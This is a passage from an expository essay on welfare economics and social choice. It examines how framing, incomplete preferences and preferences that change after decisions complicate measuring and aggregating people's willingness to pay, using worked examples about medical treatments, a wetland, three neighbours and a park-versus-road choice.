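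Hausman's definition also leaves open whether the woman will reach a preference. He argues that overall judgements must be transitive, but he does not argue that sound reasoning always produces a ranking. She could think about everything she considers relevant and still be unable to say which treatment is better.

### When a small improvement doesn't settle it

An economist might say that a woman who can't rank the treatments is indifferent between them. One can test this by slightly improving one option. Suppose she does not prefer surgery (*S*) to radiotherapy (*R*) or the reverse, and the hospital then offers a new anaesthetic that makes recovery from surgery a day shorter. Call the improved operation *S*+. If she were indifferent, the improvement would tip the balance:

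if *S*+ ≻ *S* and *S* ~ *R*, then *S*+ ≻ *R*.

If she prefers *S*+ to *S* but still doesn't prefer *S*+ to *R*, she was not indifferent between *S* and *R*. Since she doesn't prefer either treatment to the other, her preferences are incomplete.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as a mark of incommensurability, by which he means that neither option is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options may still be comparable, because one thing can be "on a par" with another as well as better, worse or equal. An operation that killed 60 patients out of 100 and left only five alive after five years would clearly be worse than radiotherapy. It could then be improved one patient at a time until it matched the real operation. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could turn two comparable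 options into incomparable ones. On her view, then, the real operation must still be comparable with radiotherapy, although it is neither better, worse nor equal.

Critics can reply that similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes. John Broome has argued that many of these cases involve vagueness instead. On his view, there is no sharp point at which the operation becomes better, so for a range of survival rates it is neither true nor false that it is better. Or the woman may have a preference that she can't identify, in which case shortening the recovery by a day would not remove her doubt. The small-improvement test rules out indifference only if she is right about her own attitudes.

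Raz and Chang are mainly concerned with how good the options are, but people's preferences can have gaps for similar reasons. Thoma describes someone choosing between flats who cares about size, the length of her commute and being close to nature. Her preferences about each may be precise, but her attitudes may not determine how much extra space makes up for ten more minutes on the train. Calling her indifferent doesn't help, because she would then have to know the exact size at which one flat became preferable to the other.

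This offers a simple explanation of the woman's answers. If her attitudes don't settle the choice, the doctor's wording can sway her either way without causing a mistake, so there is no bias to remove. Thoma argues that purifiers commit a "precision fallacy" when they reason that because people ought to have precise preferences, their welfare can already be measured precisely. Even if the woman has to settle on one treatment, it need not have been the right one for her before she chose it.

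Assuming that people have a true preference can also mislead policy-makers. Thoma notes that discussions of nudges tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option. Thoma also notes that using prospect theory to correct people's choices imposes a neutral attitude to risk. Such assumptions may be defensible, but they add someone else's values to the person's own. A doctor who recommends surgery because it leaves more patients alive after five years has likewise decided how much an early death should count.

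People don't need complete preferences to avoid being exploited. Defenders of complete preferences warn that a person with gaps can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose the woman has a place booked for *S*+. She doesn't prefer it to radiotherapy, so she might agree to swap. She doesn't prefer radiotherapy to *S* either, so she might swap again and end up with *S*, which is worse than *S*+. But she can avoid this by remembering that she gave up *S*+ and refusing the second swap. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never trades anything is also safe from such losses, even if no set of preferences could explain her behaviour.

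It is hard to tell a gap in someone's preferences from a bias by their choices alone. Suppose the woman accepts surgery with up to 15 deaths per 100 operations when she hears survival figures, but no more than 5 when she hears death figures. She may have no preference for or against surgery when the risk is between 5 and 15, or she may have a firm limit of 10 that each description shifts by five. Showing her both descriptions together would help. If she then names a limit and sticks to it, bias becomes more plausible, though she may have made up her mind only at that point. If she stays undecided even when the risk is slightly reduced, that points to a gap.

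### Sugden's case for opportunity

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, would stop looking for the true preference. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. A person can value being free to choose without knowing what she will choose, or whether she would choose the same if the options were described differently. Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at 80 you will want to spend it on a world cruise or on stray dogs.

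He also doubts that there are stable aims beneath people's unstable choices. A person's aims may depend on what she is thinking about just as much as her choice of snack does. He therefore addresses *The Community of Advantage* to citizens, rather than to a planner who would satisfy their preferences. Citizens can consider what each of them would want from markets and governments and agree on rules that benefit them all. The woman may see nothing wrong with having felt differently about the two descriptions, and on this approach she doesn't have to be consistent for others to respect her decision.

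Thoma accepts part of Sugden's criticism but argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it, so there is less reason to adopt something as radical as Sugden's opportunity approach. She would start from the person's current interests and ask what good reasoning would recommend. Sugden replies that those interests may also change with the context. That is a serious problem if a patient's deepest concerns change with her doctor's wording, but evidence that people's choices change doesn't show that everything they care about changes too. Bernheim also answers Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) and argues that the opportunity approach has its own limitations.

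Sunstein objects that what matters most is the kind of life people are able to have, so their agreement to an exchange can't be enough to justify it. Sugden replies that an outside observer would judge this way, whereas he is advising citizens about their own interests. According to Sugden, Sunstein also says that some errors are so obvious, and their effects so important, that policy-makers can act without first defining error. This is persuasive for tariffs and misread numbers, where people would quickly agree that they had made a mistake. It helps much less with the woman, since neither of her answers is obviously the mistaken one.

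The opportunity approach also has a gap here. The patient has the same two treatments available whichever figures the doctor reads out, so counting her opportunities doesn't help the doctor decide what to say. Sugden could reply that patients would agree in advance to a rule requiring doctors to give both sets of figures. That rule would be sensible, but the doctor would still have to choose which set to give first.

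The approach is even harder to apply to a wetland. The woman can have surgery while another patient has radiotherapy, but neighbours can't each choose whether the same marsh survives. An agency has to make one decision for all of them, including those who would have answered differently if it had asked in another way.

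## Adding up values that depend on how people are asked

When an agency makes one decision for everybody, asking more people cancels out random errors in their answers but not a push that the wording gives to all of them. Write *v*ᵢ for person *i*'s value, *s*(*f*) for the shift that frame *f* produces in everyone who answers under it, and *e*ᵢ for whatever affects her answer alone, such as a slip or a bad mood. Then

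her answer = *v*ᵢ + *s*(*f*) + *e*ᵢ.

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the average answer of *n* people is

average value + *s*(*f*) + an error of about σ/√*n*,

where σ is the typical size of one person's error. If σ is $50, the average is off by about $5 with 100 people and by about 50 cents with 10,000. But if the wording adds $15 to everyone's answer, it adds $15 to the average in both surveys. The larger survey only gives a more precise estimate of a figure that includes the $15.

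Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay for Health*, measured a shift of this kind. They asked Spanish adults what share of their monthly spending they would give up for a year of perfect health. They started with an offer of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random, then made a second offer, and then asked people to name their own limit. Compared with people who first saw 25%, those who first saw 12.5% would give up about 7 percentage points less, and those who first saw 50% would give up about 10 points more.

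Treating the shift as the same for everyone is a simplification, but it fits most of what Burone and Leitner found. The 50% offer had less effect on people with a university education and on people who found the scenario easy to imagine. They found no such differences by age, gender or several other characteristics, and none in a second analysis based on the size of the offers.

Comparing two wordings shows only the difference between their shifts. If one wording draws an average of $60 and another draws $30, the shifts could be $30 and zero, zero and −$30, or $15 and −$15. Adding $10 to everyone's value and subtracting $10 from every shift would leave all the answers unchanged. So even if people have true values, an agency cannot tell from the answers which wording has a shift of zero, however many answers it collects.

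A shift in stated values does less harm when an agency only compares projects. If the same wording adds $15 to what people say they would pay for a wetland and for a library, the more valuable project still ranks higher. But the result depends on whether the agency asks about things separately or together. Suppose four small marshes are worth $5 each to a household, and the wording adds $15 to each answer. Four separate questions would give a total of $80, while one question about all four would give $35.

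### Three people and one project

Suppose that three neighbours are considering a project, and that what each says it is worth depends on the frame:

| | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $10 | $50 |
| Sam | $20 | $40 |
| Tess | $30 | $45 |
| Total | $60 | $135 |

If the project costs $90, it fails under a frame that draws everyone's lowest answer and passes under one that draws everyone's highest, so whoever words the question decides the outcome. The result is the same under both frames only if the project costs less than $60 or more than $135.

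Replacing the sum with a vote would not help. If each neighbour had to pay $30, then under the low frame Ruth and Sam would vote against the project and Tess would be indifferent, but under the high frame all three would vote for it.

The range of totals is so wide because each frame shifts all three neighbours' answers in the same direction. Suppose instead that Ruth, Sam and Tess answered $50, $20 and $30 under one frame, and $10, $40 and $45 under the other. The totals would be $100 and $95, and the project would pass either way. But someone who could choose the frame separately for each neighbour could still get a total as low as $60 or as high as $135.

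The agency could use several wordings and average the results. With one wording that produces low values and one that produces high values, the average total is $97.50 and the project passes. With two low wordings and one high one, the average is $85 and the project fails. Whoever chooses the set of wordings can therefore still determine whether the project passes, as they could by choosing a single wording.

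### Counting only choices that never conflict

One way to avoid favouring a frame is to accept only the judgements that hold under all of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Ruth would choose the project under either frame if it cost her less than $10, and under neither if it cost her more than $50. At any price in between, her choice depends on the frame, so the rule doesn't rank the project against keeping the money, and her WTP is given by two figures, $10 and $50.

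The rule can leave options unranked even when there are no frames. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it offers thirty. One could argue that buying nothing is best for him, because he chose it from the largest selection, or that strawberry is best, because he picks it when the choice is less overwhelming. Bernheim and Rangel accept both judgements as possible and rank neither option above the other.

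The rule never ranks options in a circle, so a planner who follows it can't become a money pump. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice the analyst has accepted as relevant. Anyone who wants an answer about Ruth at $30 must therefore reject one of her choices.

For groups, they adapt the idea of a Pareto optimum, an outcome with no alternative that is better for everyone. In their weakest sense, an outcome is acceptable if there is no alternative that everyone would choose over it under all frames. Suppose the neighbours' project costs $54, and Ruth pays $8, Sam $18 and Tess $28. All three would choose the project under both frames, so doing nothing is not acceptable. If the project costs $150 and they pay $55, $45 and $50, all three would choose to do without it under both frames, so the project is not acceptable.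 At a cost of $90, both the project and doing nothing are acceptable, so the agency can't use this test to choose between them.

Real agencies would get guidance even less often, because they can't set each household's payment according to what it would be willing to pay. One household that would lose under every frame prevents a unanimous verdict for a project. That would be true even if nobody's answers depended on wording, but frames make unanimity even harder to reach. In the disease problem, for example, the rule could not rank the programmes for the many students whose choice depended on the wording.

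Bernheim and Rangel also show that a competitive market produces an acceptable outcome in this sense for almost any pattern of consumer behaviour, as long as the analyst counts every choice. This partly reflects how little their test rules out. If a random number leads a student to pay $50 for a keyboard she would otherwise have refused at $20, an analyst using the test can't conclude that she would have been better off keeping her money.

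Analysts can decide more cases with the rule if they set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If there were evidence that the neighbours had misread the high frame, the agency could use the low total of $60 and reject the project at $90. The rule also works better when framing effects are small, because the range is narrower. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their method approaches the usual answer as these effects shrink.

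### People whom the frame does not move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the people who would choose the same option under either frame. An analyst can often work out how many such people there are, even if each person answers only once.

Suppose an agency asks households whether they would pay $50 to protect a wetland, randomly giving each household one of two wordings. With the favourable wording 70% say yes, compared with 40% with the unfavourable one. Suppose also that nobody would say yes only to the unfavourable wording. Then 40% of households would say yes to either wording, 30% would say no to either, and the remaining 30% would say yes only to the favourable wording. Among the 70% whose answers don't depend on the wording, four in seven, or 57%, say they would pay.

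The reasoning also requires that the wording does not change what people want and that consistent answers reflect real preferences. The second condition can fail if both wordings share a fault. For example, some people may say yes under either wording because they will never have to pay, and Goldin and Reck's method would count them as wanting to pay.

The agency's conclusion about all households depends on what it assumes about the 30% whose answers follow the wording. If it assumes nothing, the share of all households who prefer to pay could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and it is a majority only if more than a third of the 30% prefer to pay. If the agency assumes that this group has the same preferences as the consistent households, the overall share is 57%. If it decides that this group has no preference worth counting, it would report the 57% as a share of the consistent households only.

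A milder assumption is that people with similar characteristics have similar preferences, whether or not the wording affects their answers. Suppose half of the households visit the wetland and half do not:

| | Yes, favourable wording | Yes, unfavourable wording | Want to pay, among consistent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Non-visitors | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 57% |

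Non-visitors make up half of the population but two-thirds of the people whose answers change with the wording. If, among both visitors and non-visitors, these people have the same preferences as those who answer consistently, the overall share who want to pay is the average of 75% and 33%, or 54%.

Matching the groups in this way won't work if they differ in ways that weren't recorded. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily the frame affects people without changing what they want. A researcher could have some people memorise a ten-digit number before they answer, which should make more of them follow the wording. Comparing these people with the rest would reveal the preferences of those who are consistent only when not distracted. The researcher would still have to assume something about people who follow the wording even when they can concentrate.

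Goldin and Reck applied their methods to workplace pensions, where the frame is whether the employer enrols staff unless they object. Employees' sensitivity to this default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol, so assuming the two were unconnected would have been wrong. Under assumptions that Goldin and Reck consider plausible, most employees preferred to take part, although those likely to leave the firm within two years were more inclined not to.

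If some people respond in the opposite direction, the analyst learns much less. A voter who dislikes obvious persuasion, for example, might say yes only to the unfavourable wording. If 70% say yes to the favourable wording and 40% to the unfavourable one, up to 30% of people could be like this, and the share who prefer to pay could be anything from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck show that a majority could choose one option under each frame even though most people prefer the other.

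Randomising the wording does not solve the problem either. Suppose 56% of voters always support a proposal, 24% always oppose it and 20% follow the wording. If each voter gets one of two opposing wordings at random, half of the 20% vote yes and total support is 66%, just short of a two-thirds majority. Among voters who don't follow the wording, support is 70%. Random wording pulls the result towards 50% because the voters who follow it split evenly, whatever they want.

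The same approach can give a range for total WTP if the agency asks about several costs. At each cost, the share who would really prefer to pay lies between the shares who say yes under the two wordings, provided nobody responds to the wording in the opposite direction. The true total then lies between the totals for the two wordings. If those totals are $3 million and $6 million and the wetland costs $4 million to protect, the cost falls within the range, so the agency still needs an assumption about the households whose answers depend on the wording.

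### Choosing one frame for a moral reason

An agency could instead pick one frame and defend it without claiming that it reveals true values. The NOAA panel on contingent valuation did something like this in 1993 when it advised researchers unsure about a survey's design to choose the version that tends to produce lower WTP. That protects a company from paying for losses that nobody suffered, but it undercompensates the public if the higher answers are closer to what people would give up. In the example of the three neighbours, an agency following this advice would get a total of $60 and reject the project at $90.

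The agency makes a similar moral decision when it chooses between WTP and willingness to accept according to what people are entitled to. The two questions concern different changes rather than different descriptions of one change, but the total again depends on a moral argument as well as on people's answers.

It is harder to say who may choose the frame. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, so if people choose the frame themselves, which seems the most respectful option, their answer may depend on how that question is worded. Asking them which wording to use would raise the same problem again. An official who has already seen both totals should not choose the frame either, because if the project costs $90, choosing the frame would amount to deciding on the project.

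It would be better for a legislature or an independent body to set a rule before anyone knows which projects it will help. The rule could require agencies to use the same wording for all projects of a kind and to report how much the total changes under other wordings. This would prevent an agency from choosing a wording to get the result it wants, though it would not make the chosen wording correct. People who disagreed with the rule could argue about it openly, which they can't do if an analyst chooses the wording while drafting a questionnaire.

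### What Arrow's theorem takes as given

There is an older and better-known difficulty with combining people's values. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow, who later helped to lead the NOAA panel, asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one could meet a few modest conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
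2. The collective ranking is always complete and transitive.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting, for example, can break the second condition because the majority's preferences can go in a circle. Suppose Ruth ranks a wetland first, a library second and a road third. Sam ranks the library first, then the road, then the wetland. Tess ranks the road first, then the wetland, then the library. Two of the three prefer the wetland to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the wetland.

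An agency that adds up dollar amounts breaks the fourth condition. Its ranking of the wetland and the library depends on how much people would pay for each, which means it also depends on how they rank combinations such as the wetland with $60 less to spend. Many people think departing from Arrow's conditions is justified here, because a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is.

Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings that people already have. If people construct their rankings when asked, the rule for combining them has no settled input. Either problem can occur without the other. In the example of the wetland, library and road, each neighbour could keep the same ranking however the question was asked, and the majority's preferences would still go in a circle. In the disease problem there were only two programmes, so Arrow's theorem did not apply, but the majority still reversed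 with the wording. Giving one person all the power avoids Arrow's problem, but that dictator's decisions would still depend on the frame if his own preferences did.

Using dollar amounts avoids Arrow's theorem, but those amounts may change more with the wording of the question than a simple ranking would.

### Combining incomplete rankings

If the neighbours' answers depend on the frame because their preferences have gaps, an agency could combine only the preferences people are sure of. This doesn't remove Arrow's difficulty if the collective ranking still has to be complete. A rule for incomplete rankings must also handle complete ones, since some people may have no gaps, and Arrow's proof applies to those cases. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Maria Silvia Pini, Francesca Rossi and colleagues, 2009) extends his result to incomplete rankings, under certain conditions on the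 collective ranking.

Allowing gaps in the collective ranking makes more difference. One rule that does so ranks one option above another only if everyone does. It is transitive, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and has no dictator. But anyone can block a ranking. John Weymark showed in 1984 that if the collective ranking may be incomplete but must be transitive, and Arrow's conditions on unanimity and on comparing two options still hold, some group forms an oligarchy. Its members get their way whenever they all agree, and each can block a ranking opposite to their own. If the rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchy must include everyone.

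When individual people's preferences also have gaps, a unanimity rule can rank even fewer pairs of options, because a person who can't rank two options has the same effect as one who disagrees. More outcomes then count as acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with two people trading two goods. If both have ordinary preferences, the efficient ways of dividing the goods form a thin curve. If an anchor affects one person's choices, the curve becomes a band. They cite Michael Mandler (2006), who finds a similar result more generally for incomplete preferences.

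Another approach uses the strength of preferences. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon (2015) extended this to incomplete preferences by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. Society then has a set of weighted sums, and prefers one option to another when every sum favours it.

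For the three neighbours, this resembles approving the project only if both totals, $60 and $135, exceed its cost. These results are a reason to treat a range as a legitimate answer rather than a sign that the survey failed. But they give no guidance to an agency that has to choose when the cost falls inside the range.

### When richer people's answers count for more

The sums so far give every dollar equal weight, but a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose a quieter street would benefit two households equally, and each would give up 0.1% of its income for it. The household with $25,000 a year would pay $25, and the one with $100,000 would pay $100. An agency that adds up WTP would treat the quiet as four times as valuable for the richer household.

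Distributional weights are one remedy. The analyst multiplies each household's WTP by

(average income ÷ household income)^η,

where η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 1 and average income is $50,000, the poorer household gets a weight of 2 and the richer one a weight of 0.5. Their answers of $25 and $100 both become $50.

The choice of η is partly empirical and partly ethical. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to appraising public spending, used 1.3, which would give these households weights of about 2.5 and 0.4. In 2023 the White House budget office allowed agencies to use weights based on an η of 1.4, but in 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke that guidance.

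The economist Arnold Harberger argued in 1978 that weights could justify wasteful projects. With a weight of 2 for a poorer household and 0.5 for a richer one, a project that gave the poorer household $1 could pass even if it cost the richer one $3.90, although a direct payment would help the poorer household far more cheaply. The objection is strong where the government can and will make such payments. If it won't, refusing to use weights leaves the poorer household with neither the project nor the money.

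Weights do nothing to remove framing effects, and they can make them matter more. Suppose an agency can reduce noise on only one of two streets with equal numbers of households. Under one wording, households with $25,000 would pay $30 each and households with $100,000 would pay $80. Under another, everyone would pay $15 less. With η equal to 1, the weighted amounts are:

| | Poorer street | Richer street |
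|---|---|---|
| First wording | $60 | $40 |
| Second wording | $30 | $32.50 |

Without weights, the richer street has the higher value under both wordings, because both streets' answers fall by the same amount. With weights, the $15 fall counts as $30 on the poorer street and $7.50 on the richer one, so which street gets the quiet depends on the wording. Weights also can't correct for people who differ only in how they use dollars to express the same strength of feeling, a difference Kahneman and colleagues found in their surveys.

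### Comparing how well off people are

Analysts can also use WTP to measure how well off each person is, rather than attaching a weight to each dollar. A person's equivalent income is her income minus what she would pay to reach some reference condition, such as perfect health. An agency can then give priority to those with the lowest equivalent incomes, even if they couldn't pay much for a project. Suppose a man earns $40,000 but would give up $20,000 of it for perfect health, while a woman in perfect health earns $25,000. His equivalent income is $20,000 and hers is $25,000, so he is worse off by this measure even though he earns more.

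The comparison depends on the reference condition, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as an ethical rather than empirical choice. Perfect health is a natural reference because nearly everyone wants it, but there is no obvious equivalent for working hours or family life. Other ways of comparing people also require a choice of scale. An earlier draft of their review, *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income* (2024), discusses utilities that researchers infer from people's choices between gambles. These utilities become comparable only after someone fixes two points on everyone's scale, for example by setting death at 0 and good health at 1.

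Equivalent income depends on willingness to pay, so it also changes with how people are asked. Suppose Inés spends €1,500 a month and Marta spends €1,300. When asked one way, Inés would give up 15% of her spending for perfect health and Marta 3%. When asked another way, Inés would give up 25% and Marta 13%.

| | Inés has left | Marta has left |
|---|---|---|
| First question | €1,275 | €1,261 |
| Second question | €1,125 | €1,131 |

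Marta is worse off according to the first question and Inés according to the second, even though the change in wording affected them equally as a share of spending.

Burone and Leitner investigated how often this happens, using spending instead of income. Each person had seen only one opening offer, so Burone and Leitner estimated what she would have said after the other two. They assumed that she would have held the same rank in every group. For example, someone whose answer was higher than 60% of the answers in her own group would also have been higher than 60% in each of the others. They then ranked one person above another only if she was better off under all three opening offers. About 9% of pairs could not be ranked. Among people with similar spending, the figure was between 7% and 12%.

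A second method predicted each person's answer from characteristics such as health and education. Within groups with similar spending, it left between 14% and 34% of pairs unranked. These higher figures may overstate the problem, because the method removes most of the individual differences in what people said, which makes differences in their sensitivity to the opening offer matter more. But the survey varied only the opening offer, and other changes in wording could leave more pairs unranked under either method.

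To fill the gaps, Burone and Leitner also ranked people by whichever opening offer made each of them look worst off, a rule similar to one that Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert proposed in 2013. With the first method, this reversed the order of about 8% of all pairs compared with the ranking based on people's actual answers. The rule reflects the moral view that overlooking someone who is badly off is worse than helping someone who is better off than she seems. The NOAA panel's advice also favours one kind of mistake over another, but it protects the company that has to pay rather than people who may be in need.

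## Preferences that change during the collective decision

A decision can change the values it was based on. People who opposed a new road may come to like it after using it for a year, much as bidders may come to value a good at the price they keep seeing. Yet a rule for combining values usually treats them as fixed while the agency decides, even if it treats each one as a range.

This differs from the effect of a question's wording, which can draw different answers from the same person before anyone has decided anything. It also differs from the changes that come with age, which would happen whatever a town decided to build. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people care more about close relationships.

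*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) makes a similar distinction for repeated group votes. It calls preferences adaptive if they respond to earlier decisions, as when a diner doesn't want to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row. Preferences that change for outside reasons are non-adaptive, as when she wants a meatless meal on Fridays.

To find out whether a town's decision changed its residents' values, a researcher would have to ask them the same question in the same words before and after it. She would also need a similar town that decided differently, to show how much people's values would have changed anyway.

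### A park or a road

Suppose three residents have to choose between a park and a road on one piece of land. Each values a year with the park at 10 and a year with the road at 6, in hundreds of dollars. After a year with the road, each would value the road at 12 and the park at 4. A year with the park would leave their values unchanged. The table shows the totals.

| | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|
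| Today's values | 30 | 18 |
| Values after living with a road | 12 | 36 |

Today's values favour the park, 30 to 18, but residents surveyed later will approve of whichever project the town builds, even the road (36 to 12). Their approval therefore can't show which decision was right.

A better survey would not solve this problem, because the residents' answers could be the same under every wording today and still change by next year. But it would help to know why their values changed. They may have found that the road saved more time than they expected, in which case their later values rest on better information. They may have got used to the noise. Or they may have bought cars, so the road is now more useful to them even though their tastes are the same.

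### When each decision changes the next vote

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model a group that makes a series of decisions, each of which can change what its members want. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' opinions of that cause are likely to change, and this should affect which cause it chooses next.

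They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the system is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Here the state is the profile, which lists how every member currently ranks the options, and the action is the option the group chooses. Write *s* for the current profile, *s*′ for the next one and *a* for the decision. Then

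*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ,

where each *P*ᵢ is the probability that person *i* moves from her old ranking to her new one after decision *a*. If each of three residents has a one-in-two chance of coming to prefer the road after a year with it, all three will switch with probability one in eight. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that people change their minds independently once the group has decided, so the model leaves out neighbours who persuade one another.

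Like a voting rule, a policy in this model assigns a decision to every possible preference profile. Parkes and Procaccia can therefore look for the policy that yields the most reward over time among those that meet some standard of fair voting.

The standard can determine which option is chosen. Suppose two residents prefer the park and one prefers the road, but a year with the road would lead all three to prefer it, while the park would change nobody's mind. A planner rewarded only in years when her choice is everyone's favourite would build the road, because it earns a reward every year after the first and the park never earns one. If she instead had to pick any option that a majority prefers to each of the others, she would build the park. But this requirement depends only on current preferences, not on how they arose, so it would select the road in a town that already has the road and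 has come to prefer it.

The number of profiles grows very quickly. Ten people ranking three options can produce about 60 million profiles. But if all ten respond to decisions in the same way, a planner only needs to know how many people hold each of the six possible rankings, which leaves 3,003 cases. Parkes and Procaccia use this shortcut to show that a computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time even for a large group, as long as there are few options and few types of member. They take the probabilities of change as given, but estimating them for a real town would probably be the hardest part.

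### Adding up satisfaction over time

Instead of a ranking, Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, give each person a utility for every option. They ask what the planner's reward should be and impose four conditions on how it ranks options within a profile:

1. If everyone gets more utility from one option than from another, the first earns a higher reward.
2. The ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two.
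3. The ranking doesn't depend on which person has which utilities.
4. The ranking stays the same if someone adds a constant to all of one person's utilities, or multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

Adapting a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, they prove that a reward meets these conditions exactly when it ranks the options in each profile by total utility. Write *U*ᵢ(*x*) for person *i*'s utility from option *x*, and *R*(*U*, *x*) for the reward from choosing *x* when the profile is *U*. Then

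*R*(*U*, *x*) ≥ *R*(*U*, *y*) exactly when Σ*U*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ Σ*U*ᵢ(*y*).

Kulkarni and Neth then have the planner maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, multiplying each year's reward by a discount factor γ for every year of delay. If the residents' values are utilities and the town's choice is permanent, the two options are worth

park: 30 + 30γ + 30γ² + … = 30/(1 − γ)

road: 18 + 36γ + 36γ² + … = 18 + 36γ/(1 − γ).

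The road is worth more than the park whenever γ is above two-thirds. With γ at 0.9, for example, the road scores 342 and the park 300. A patient planner would therefore build the road even though every resident currently prefers the park.

Parkes and Procaccia thought that an organisation should never choose an option when all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this may be a good rule for a series of votes but not for promoting long-run welfare. Their reply is plausible if the residents will benefit from something they can't yet appreciate, but much less so if the road merely changes how they use the scale.

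Their conditions can't distinguish these cases. Suppose we subtract 5 from each utility that the residents have after living with the road, so that the road gives each of them 7 and the park −1. Under the fourth condition, this changes nothing, because the road is still better by 8 for everyone. But the road now gives a total of 21 a year instead of 36, and the park wins however patient the planner is. The long-run sum depends on how satisfied people are under different profiles, but the conditions only compare options within one profile. The approach also assumes that the planner can compare different people's gains and knows how likely each change is.

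### One person's past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers the same problem for a single person in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). He argues that someone whose values change should treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and choose by a weighted average of their utilities, in which the weights may differ.

For one of the residents, the average favours the park if her present self has more than two-thirds of the weight and the self who has lived with the road has the rest. With equal weights, the park scores 7 and the road 9. But the self who loves the road will exist only if the town builds it. If she counts only the selves that each decision would produce, the park scores 10, and the road scores higher only if her present self has less than a third of the weight. Before she can calculate an average, she therefore has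 to decide whether to count a self who may never exist.

It is also hard to decide how much weight to give a person's past preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young and no longer cares about it. If his past preference gets enough weight, he ought to write poems he doesn't want to write. Giving past preferences no weight avoids this, but it makes it harder to explain why people should ever keep their old commitments.

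Another objection is that the present self has to set the weights, and its authority is in question. Pettigrew's defenders can answer that nobody avoids setting weights, since someone who acts only on today's values has given her other selves a weight of zero.

### Discussion as a way of forming preferences

Some groups set out to change their members' preferences before they decide. List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that formal theorists of democracy have focused on combining people's preferences, while political philosophers widely accept that democracy also needs reasoned, well-informed discussion. If people have no settled value for a wetland, a discussion lets them construct one openly, with more time and information than a survey interview gives them.

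In deliberative valuation, people learn about an environmental good and discuss it before putting a value on it. The organisers may ask each person what she would pay, or ask the group to agree on a sum. These questions differ because someone helping to decide what her town should spend on a wetland is judging what would be fair or sensible for everyone, which may have little to do with what her own household would pay.

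Discussion can change environmental priorities. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine deliberative polls, six of them for electricity companies in Texas. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the original questions again.

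In the poll for one Texas company, SWEPCO, 69% of participants with a clear first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants, and 17% wanted energy conservation. After a weekend of discussion, 29% put wind or solar first and 51% put conservation first. The participants ranked policies and didn't state what they would pay, so the poll doesn't show how discussion affects WTP. But the top priority the company found would have depended on whether it asked people before or after the weekend.

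### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether discussion makes a group's rankings easier to combine. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. One issue in the polls was how far towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property taxes. The options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. If rankings are single-peaked along this line, someone whose favourite is voluntary agreements will prefer state incentives to compulsory sharing.

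If an odd number of voters all fit the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option by a majority. Majority preferences then can't go in a circle, which is the kind of problem that Arrow's theorem generalises. The majority preferences of Ruth, Sam and Tess did go in a circle. No line could fit all three people, because the wetland, the library and the road were each somebody's last choice, and the middle option on a line of three never is.

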